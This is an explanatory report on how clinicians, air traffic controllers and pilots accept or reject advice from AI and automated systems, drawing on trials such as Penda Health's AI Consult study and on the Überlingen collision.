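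The 60-point fall from 79.7% to 19.8% is the difference between scores with right advice and scores with wrong advice, so wrong advice may not account for all of it. The researchers acknowledged, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, that they had not measured how the radiologists did without AI. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60% on its own, right advice added about 20 points and wrong advice took away about 40. Jabbour's heatmap experiment did include decisions without AI, and compared with those, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points.

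The figures also don't measure how often the radiologists accepted the wrong suggestion. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist could reject the suggested category and still choose a different wrong one.

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The simulated system also displayed heatmaps, but these evidently did not help the radiologists catch its mistakes.

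### Physicians trained to question an LLM

One possible remedy is to teach professionals that AI makes mistakes and how to look for them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All of them had already completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their answers critically.

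Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ordinary reference sources. They could also choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 physicians. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

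The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score, described in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025). For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a top diagnosis, and up to three next steps. A plausible diagnosis earned one point, and each of the other answers earned one point if it was partly right or reasonable and two if it was fully right. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

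Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference in the preprint was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the average scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points.

These averages understate the effect of a single error because three of the six cases had none. If both groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. If the physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT were also unaffected, the loss among those who did was closer to 40 points. Even so, many physicians were not misled. Under the first assumption, the group with planted errors still scored about 62% for its top diagnosis on the flawed cases.

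As in Dratsch's experiment, the researchers compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so some of the difference may be the benefit of good recommendations. Sánchez points out that the trial also had no group of untrained physicians. It therefore shows that the training did not make physicians immune, but not whether it helped, since untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 25. The same researchers have since tested whether prompts to think again reduce the effect (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

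### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that such results show the ordinary effect of wrong information, which would mislead physicians whatever its source. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may do just as badly. Qazi and colleagues can't rule this out because all their participants received advice from the same source.

In an experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written entirely by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI and some as coming from a human expert. Physicians were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports that substantial subgroups of both radiologists and less specialised physicians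 in the same experiment repeatedly followed the wrong advice.

This supports the objection as far as the label is concerned, since physicians did not defer to a mistake simply because they believed a machine had made it. But the experiment removed everything else that distinguishes AI advice from a colleague's, such as an LLM's fluent, confident language. Sánchez considers it plausible but untested that such language makes people defer more. The source may also matter more once people have seen it fail. Roy and colleagues cite work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts for identical error rates.

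If physicians have the same difficulty with a mistaken referral letter as with mistaken advice from an LLM, a course about LLMs would address the wrong problem. They would do better to practise testing any advice against the patient in front of them. The LLM's errors would be no less harmful, because a program can give the same wrong answer in every clinic that uses it, while a mistaken colleague usually misleads only the few people who ask her. A doctor who seeks a second opinion from someone using the same program may hear the same mistake again.

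### What the 7% figure counts

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate of automation bias, about 7%. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They did this alone, then again with a working AI model after a two-week break. They had a time limit for half of the images in each round.

Direct DNA sequencing, which can guide cancer treatment, may miss a mutation if tumour cells make up less than about 25% of the sample. The researchers therefore counted an estimate of the tumour-cell percentage as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. They recorded automation bias only when an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after receiving wrong advice from the AI.

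This is a strict test because it excludes mistakes the expert would have made anyway. But the researchers divided the reversals by all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right and this error was impossible. If all 28 experts rated all 20 images, they made 560 estimates, and 7% of those is about 39 reversals.

A 7% rate by this measure can occur alongside a high rate of accepting wrong advice. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for four of the 20 images, so that the experts made 112 estimates with wrong advice. If they had been right without the AI in 80 of those, 39 reversals would mean that they gave up about half of the right answers that the AI contradicted. The same caution applies to the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues report from earlier studies in other medical specialties.

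Time pressure did not make reversals more frequent, but it made them more severe, meaning that the wrong estimates were further from the truth. A simple model of how people combine their own estimate with advice shows how this can happen:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

Here w is the weight a person gives the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. Suppose an expert correctly estimates a figure at 30% and the AI's estimate is 5%. She settles on 20% if w is 0.4 and on 18% if w is 0.48. Both answers fall below the 25% threshold, so each counts as one reversal, but the second is further from the true figure.

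In the experiment, the AI's prediction influenced experts' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, although the experts' own estimates still counted for slightly more. Experts relied on the AI less if they had more years of experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

Moving towards the AI's figure can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to give half the weight to well-intentioned, independent advice, and that people usually give it only about 30%. The expert in the example compromised sensibly between two estimates but ended up on the wrong side of the threshold. She had no sign that the AI was wrong about this image.

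The same paper cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, clinicians who would be wrong in 20% of cases without the advice would be wrong in about 25% with it. This is a much smaller change than Dratsch's figures suggest, though the pooled studies covered quite different tasks, such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs.

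### Less trust, but half of the wrong advice accepted

Choudhury and colleagues counted acceptance more directly. They recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through an online survey panel. Each participant read 21 short, fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by an LLM. In 11 cases, the LLM's advice was deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on a seven-point trust scale that combined trust, transparency and willingness to act on it. They then saw whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost ten points.

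Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations they saw, or half. They rejected 112 of the 680 right ones, or 16%. After adjustment, their trust in the wrong recommendations was about 0.8 points lower on the seven-point scale than their trust in the right ones.

The researchers caution that their results don't show that individual participants recognised errors before accepting them. The average would be lower even if the people who accepted a wrong recommendation suspected nothing, as long as those who rejected it distrusted it strongly. A hospital whose staff report scepticism about an AI tool in a survey therefore still doesn't know whether they will stop its mistakes.

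Learning that the AI could be wrong did not obviously help. After four correct recommendations, 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the first wrong one. They accepted 51% of the wrong recommendations that followed, but those cases may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that the feedback was useless. Acceptance rates were 51% in the group with 45 seconds per case and 49% in the group with no time limit. That comparison is also weak because the groups saw different cases.

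Putting these acceptance rates into the earlier formula shows when such a check helps. Participants judged 942 of the 1,428 recommendations correctly, or 66%, a large improvement on the 48% they would have got right by accepting everything. If they had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would have judged only about 80% of its recommendations correctly, which is worse than accepting them all. At these rates, checking stops helping once the AI is right about 75% of the time. In practice, people would probably reject less advice from a better system, and they might also accept more of its mistakes.

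The sample limits how far these results apply to clinics. Nobody verified that the participants were nurses or physicians, and nurses do not usually make such diagnoses alone. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections. When those answers are excluded, participants accepted 52% of the wrong advice and rejected 13% of the right advice.

### Professionals who resisted

Specialists working on a familiar task may defer less. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images with AI advice. The dermatologists relied on the advice more when it was right than when it was wrong, but they mostly kept to their own judgement. That protects patients from the AI's errors, but it may also lead dermatologists to ignore good advice.

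De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child-welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible harm to a child deserve investigation, often resisted erroneous risk scores. Screeners would be likely to do this if they had information about a family that the score left out, because they could check the score against it. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, had only the mammogram, and the AI's advice was apparently based on the same image.

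Professionals can also accept part of a recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues cite research by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive-care clinicians sometimes followed parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others, or waited before acting. An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" can't record a doctor's decision to give a smaller dose and check the patient again in an hour.

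### From planted errors to real patients

Most of these experiments contained far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate.

| Study | Wrong advice in the test | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | Simulated AI |
| Eye-tracking study of breast screening | 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms in 60 cases | Working AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | ChatGPT, with errors inserted |
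| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 recommendations | LLM text, with deliberately wrong alternatives |

Researchers have a good reason to use high AI error rates in their studies. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, a radiologist who reads 50 mammograms will see about one error, which is too few to measure how often the radiologist accepts wrong advice. But the total harm from accepting wrong advice depends on how often the AI is wrong. If professionals follow 60% of wrong suggestions, an AI that is wrong 30% of the time causes 180 errors per 1,000 cases, while one that is wrong 2% of the time causes 12.

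The 60% figure might be higher when errors are rare. A radiologist who has seen 49 good suggestions in a row has little reason to suspect the fiftieth, so she may be more likely to accept a rare error than participants were to accept a frequent one. The experiments could therefore overstate how many decisions AI makes worse while understating how often people accept a wrong suggestion when they receive one.

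Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those a working system would make. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by using a model's own mistakes, but they could not control how many mistakes it made or which images it got wrong.

No patient was at risk in any of these experiments, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work, which would inflate the acceptance of wrong advice. They also couldn't examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, all of which help clinicians catch mistakes in practice. But they also had no interruptions and no waiting room full of patients. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

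Trials with real patients show whether AI support helps overall. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the number of cancers that appeared between screening rounds did not rise. Radiologists using AI may still have overlooked some cancers because the AI missed them, but they found more than enough others to offset those losses. The detection rates combine the gains and losses, so they don't show how often radiologists accepted a wrong result.

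Researchers can also look for traces of the AI in what doctors write. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes by physicians who had help from a chatbot with notes by physicians who did not. A classification analysis could barely distinguish the two groups. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. But the notes would also look similar if physicians had copied from a chatbot that usually agreed with what they would have written anyway.

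The Kenyan review counted harmful advice that reached real patients' records. The program gave harmful advice in about 8% of encounters, a much lower rate than in the experiments, but 58% of that advice appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians might have made the same decision without the program, so the 58% can't all be attributed to its influence.

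## How often professionals reject correct advice

The Kenyan program whose harmful advice sometimes reached patients' notes also gave good advice that clinicians did not use. In a later randomised trial of a newer version, researchers recorded how clinicians responded to its most serious warnings and what happened to the patients.

### How AI Consult gives advice

Clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care. At Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, they use an LLM program called AI Consult. In its first version, officers had to click a button to ask for advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026) found that they used it in 22% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, with use rising from 4% to 47% over that period. Robert Korom, whose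 team built the tool, told TIME that officers did not always have time to read the advice and often felt they didn't need it.

The review of 1,469 Kenyan encounters described earlier examined this first version. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of encounters, yet officers left their notes unchanged in 62%. An officer whose plan was already sound had nothing to change, so the 62% is not a rejection rate. Matching a guideline also doesn't guarantee good advice, since the guidance matched in at least 101 of the 115 encounters with a harmful recommendation.

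Penda rebuilt the program in January 2025 so that officers no longer had to ask. When an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns, and the officer sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and the officer can open the message or ignore it.
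- Red means a safety-critical concern. A message pops up, and the officer has to acknowledge it before going on, but can leave the plan as it is.

A red alert usually appears after the officer has left something out or chosen something that the model flags as wrong, so she has to change her own work to accept the advice.

### What the trial found

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, with AI Consult switched on for 52 of them and off for 51 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026).

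The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants, who did not know which officers had the tool, phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers estimated the absolute effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial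 to detect a halving of failures, and it was too small to confirm a more modest improvement.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw percentages are slightly better for officers working without AI Consult, but the adjusted odds ratio is better for those working with it. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but the likely cause is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, they saw 90 and 585 respectively. If patients at some clinics are more likely to return unwell whoever treats them, the group that sees more of those patients will look worse.

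These invented figures for two clinics show how that can happen:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk clinic | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Lower-risk clinic | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

Patients could do better with AI at each clinic but worse with it overall if the AI group included most of the higher-risk patients. Adjustment removes much of this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic. The published tables do not give failure rates for each clinic, so it isn't possible to confirm that this happened at Penda. Differences between individual officers may also have contributed.

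The estimated effect favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This count is less decisive than it may seem because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts. They judged 918 of them, about 92%, to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 to be neutral, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The panel then judged whether the officer had followed the advice and whether that decision was justified. The table combines the totals in the paper with the counts in its flow diagram.

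| What the officer did | Safe advice | Other advice | All alerts | Decision judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 180 | 15 | 195 (19.5%) | 180 |
| Followed it partly | 532 | 41 | 573 (57.3%) | 86 |
| Did not follow it | 206 | 26 | 232 (23.2%) | 18 |
| Total | 918 | 82 | 1,000 | 284 (28.4%) |

How often officers rejected good advice depends on whether partial acceptance counts as rejection. When the model's advice was safe, officers rejected it outright in 22% of cases, but did less than the model recommended in 80%.

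The 28.4% reflects the panel's judgements of officers' decisions to follow alerts or not, rather than the share of patients who got the right treatment. The paper gives no criteria for those judgements. The panel's physicians approved 92% of the decisions to follow an alert fully, 15% of the decisions to follow it partly and 8% of the decisions not to follow it. Officers fully followed safe advice 180 times, and the panel approved exactly 180 decisions to follow an alert fully. This suggests that the physicians approved of officers who did everything that good advice recommended and disapproved of most who did less. The unjustified decisions could therefore include ordering the recommended test but keeping an unnecessary antibiotic, as well as ignoring the alert completely.

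Officers may also have had reasons they didn't record, such as a medicine that was out of stock or a patient who had already gone home. Some of the panel's disapproval may therefore reflect missing notes rather than bad decisions. But unrecorded reasons are unlikely to explain all 206 outright rejections of advice that the panel considered safe.

The trial's results apply to GPT-4o as it was in May 2025, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better. If they do, clinicians who reject advice at the same rate would be rejecting more correct advice.

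### An earlier study, and a way to get alerts followed

Before the trial, Penda had given the rebuilt tool to about half of its officers at 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared the two groups between January and April 2025. They report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main period of the study, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history.

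OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it, and pairs of physicians who rated the same record agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. However, the trial's panel also found that notes were better with the tool. Among 2,000 records, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Neither study found clear evidence that patients did better. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

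One explanation is that many conditions seen in primary care clear up by themselves, so even real improvements in reasoning may barely change outcomes. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, gave this explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

In the earlier study, Penda also ran the program in the background for officers without access, recording the alerts they would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing officers the alerts had made little difference. Penda then made the program faster, had respected colleagues explain it, and told each officer how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with other officers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment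 errors grew from 4%, which might have been chance, to 13%.

But leaving an alert unresolved was not always a mistake. Physician raters found no treatment error in 32% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, and no diagnostic error in 54% of visits where the final diagnosis alert was red. Penda's score counts every unresolved alert the same way, so an officer can improve their ranking by accepting bad advice as well as good.

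An alert may also go unresolved because nobody read it. Early in the study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that stage, alerts did not appear reliably on officers' screens, and Penda could not tell whether the officer had seen them.

### Rejecting advice almost at random

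An experiment in Nigeria gives another reason to be cautious about judging advice from records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 visits to two clinics in Kano. A community health worker examined each patient, drafted a care plan, read an LLM's comments and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined the patient, provided the actual treatment, and later compared the health worker's two plans.

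The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. The recommendations were about as likely to move the health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as towards them, so the low rate does not necessarily show severe under-reliance. The more serious problem was that the health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that moved them closer. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and said the advice was helpful, but their revised plans were no closer to the physicians'.

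Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes rated the LLM-assisted plans more highly. The physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests did not show that the revised plans detected significantly more disease. An LLM can make a plan more complete and consistent on paper without making it fit the patient better. The panels in both Kenyan studies worked from records, so they may have overrated the advice and overcounted the good recommendations that officers rejected. The Nigerian study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its health workers were seeing many patients they would normally have referred to a physician.

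### Too many alerts

Clinicians were ignoring drug-safety alerts long before LLMs existed. The alerts warn prescribing doctors of problems such as a possible drug interaction or a patient's allergy. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

Many alerts are useless, so a high override rate does not prove that clinicians are rejecting good advice. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. The appropriate share was 92% for allergy alerts, many of which concern reactions that a patient no longer has or never had, but 12% for recommendations to adjust a drug for poor kidney function. Clinicians overrode between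 77% and 78% of each type.

Doctors who have dismissed dozens of useless allergy alerts may dismiss an alert about kidney function just as quickly. This is called alert fatigue. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians and found that their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so general busyness does not seem to be the main cause.

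Korom and colleagues describe the same problem in the design of AI Consult. In early tests, acknowledging one red alert could set off another before the officer had finished typing, and the model raised red alerts for missing details of the patient's history that officers at Penda do not usually record. The developers fixed the loop and relaxed the threshold for missing history. Officers gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% in later weeks. They rated only one response in eight, though, and some still complained about alert fatigue at the end.

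A hospital that counts the errors its software can detect but not the attention its alerts use up will tend to set the alert threshold too low.

### Advice that differs from one's own method

Professionals may also reject advice because they would have solved the problem differently. Air traffic controllers are good subjects for studying this because they can usually keep two aircraft safely apart in several ways, such as turning either one left or right or changing its altitude or speed.

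Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, recorded how 16 professional air traffic controllers resolved a set of simulated conflicts. In a later session, the controllers faced the same conflicts, disguised so that they would not recognise them, with advice they believed came from an automated system. Some of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest was a colleague's different but workable one.

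Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. This suggests that users are more likely to accept advice from a system that solves problems the way they do, even when the alternative is also safe. But controllers also rejected some of their own solutions. They may have distrusted advice from a machine, or they may not solve the same conflict the same way every time. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because no controllers were told that the solutions came from a colleague.

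A professional who rejects one safe solution in favour of another loses little except time, so not every rejection of correct advice is harmful. Developers could raise acceptance by training a system to imitate each user, but it would then repeat that user's mistakes and be much less useful as a second opinion.

### Confidence in one's own judgement

A professional who has already reached an answer has a reason to discount advice that contradicts it. In the 2025 experiment with 223 dermatologists mentioned earlier, Küper and colleagues had each doctor classify an image before seeing the AI's advice, then let the doctor change the answer. Researchers can therefore isolate the cases where the doctor was initially wrong and the AI was right, which are the ones where good advice could have helped.

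In 1,384 cases, the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, but they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of them (10%). They kept their answer in 86% of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and switched to a wrong answer in the other 82. Overall, their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

The 10% is much more discouraging than the 84% of correct recommendations that nurses and physicians accepted in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments measured different things. Choudhury's participants saw the AI's advice before committing to an answer, and accepting a recommendation they already agreed with counted as a success. Küper and colleagues counted only advice that required a doctor to admit a mistake, as most of Penda's red alerts do.

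More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. Confidence may explain this, but they may also have had better grounds for keeping their answers. Officers' use of Penda's first version is more direct evidence of the role of confidence. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that overconfidence is likely to limit a tool that people have to ask for advice, because someone who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis sees no reason to ask. Running the program in the background removes that obstacle, but officers still have to believe its alerts.

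### Trust lost after a visible error

People may also reject good advice because they remember bad advice from the same system. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants predicted outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the person. Most participants were not professionals working in their own field.

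Losing trust in a poor system is reasonable. But in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, where about half of the advice was wrong, average trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over 21 cases, and only in one of the two sets of cases. Participants who had trusted one recommendation more also tended to trust the next one more. If this happened because trust carries over from one case to the next, a bad recommendation could make someone doubt a good one that follows. However, the analysis was exploratory and did not test whether participants then rejected more correct advice.

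A single error is weak evidence against a system that is usually right, but a clinician may remember only the error unless she can also see the system's track record.

### When the LLM did better without the doctor

The best-known evidence that doctors fail to benefit from good advice comes from the first trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

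The trial doesn't establish how often the physicians ignored better advice from GPT-4, though many readers concluded that they had. The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case and a carefully written prompt, while the physicians chose what to ask. A physician who asked a narrow question, as one might with a search engine, may never have seen the correct diagnosis.

Later trials have been more favourable. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians cases that required decisions about what to do next. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it, so there is no clear sign that they rejected its good advice. The physicians in Chanda's study also improved with an LLM's help.

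Similar gaps appear outside written cases. Penn LDI describes a study at Cedars-Sinai, a Californian health system, in which reviewers rated 77% of an AI's treatment recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of physicians' decisions. Such a gap shows that better advice existed, but researchers would also have to record whether each physician read the recommendation before deciding in order to show that physicians rejected it.

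## Advice that must be followed before it can be checked

A dermatologist who wrongly rejects an AI's advice can often correct the mistake at the next appointment. An airline pilot who receives a resolution advisory may be half a minute from a collision, and international standards expect her to start the manoeuvre within five seconds. Aviation authorities have therefore decided in advance that she should follow the advisory, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, and discuss it afterwards.

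### How the system chooses a manoeuvre

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). People wrote its rules, so it is not AI in the usual sense, but pilots have more experience obeying it than any other advisory software. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft every five seconds, or every second if one is a threat. Their transponders reply with each aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS uses the time each reply takes to calculate the aircraft's distance, and uses the signal to estimate its direction, which is less accurate.

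It then estimates the time to closest approach, roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. Two jets 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds. If the time and the projected miss distance are both small enough, the crew hear a traffic alert, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft. At cruising altitude, the alert typically comes about 48 seconds before closest approach. If the threat persists, a resolution advisory follows at about 35 seconds. Both come later at lower altitudes.

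TCAS chooses the advisory by projecting a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical space between the aircraft, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that achieves a required minimum separation, such as 400 feet. If both aircraft have the system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". One crew then climbs and the other descends, without having to speak to each other.

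A delay of a few seconds can leave the pilot too close to the other aircraft. Suppose two aircraft in level flight at the same height are 25 seconds from meeting when one pilot receives an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If she responds after five seconds, at the standard acceleration of a quarter of gravity, she passes about 460 feet below the other aircraft. If she first spends another five seconds looking for it, she passes about 335 feet below, which is less than the 400-foot minimum.

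### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the two aircraft received coordinated advisories at about the same time, the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

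One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory and descended too. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's crew received an advisory to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

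The planes would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller's plan, with the Boeing staying level, or if both had followed the system's plan, with the Tupolev climbing. The controller couldn't see the system's advisories on his screen, so he didn't know that he was sending the Tupolev the same way as the Boeing.

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found the international rules on responding to advisories ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The BFU's widest criticism was of the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide. It concluded that crews must comply with an advisory immediately and then tell the controller, because checking it first with the controller or other instruments could use up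 the time needed to avoid a collision.

The same problem had occurred in a near miss over Japan in 2001. The crew of a Japan Airlines 747 followed a controller's instruction instead of their advisory. According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, a last-second manoeuvre kept them a few metres from another airliner. The two aircraft carried 677 people.

### The rule and its exceptions

The international rules now give advisories priority. Under guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, a pilot must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must tell the controller about any resulting deviation. Once controllers know that a crew is responding to an advisory, they stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from others.

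Crews may decline an advisory if they believe that following it would endanger the aircraft. US guidance also lets them decline if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it. This exception is risky because a pilot at night or in busy airspace may be looking at the wrong aircraft. The other crew may also be manoeuvring on the assumption that she will follow her own advisory. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation."

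A warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground takes priority over TCAS advisories, so TCAS withdraws them during the warning and for ten seconds afterwards. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, points out that false satellite-navigation signals can trigger ground warnings at cruising height, leaving the aircraft without advisories for as long as the warnings last.

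### How often pilots comply

Pilots follow the rule much less consistently than its wording suggests. *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar data from more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe to examine 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. A summary of the work, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski), classified only 38% as followed. Crews ignored another 58% or flew them in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still not flying almost a third of the advisories correctly.

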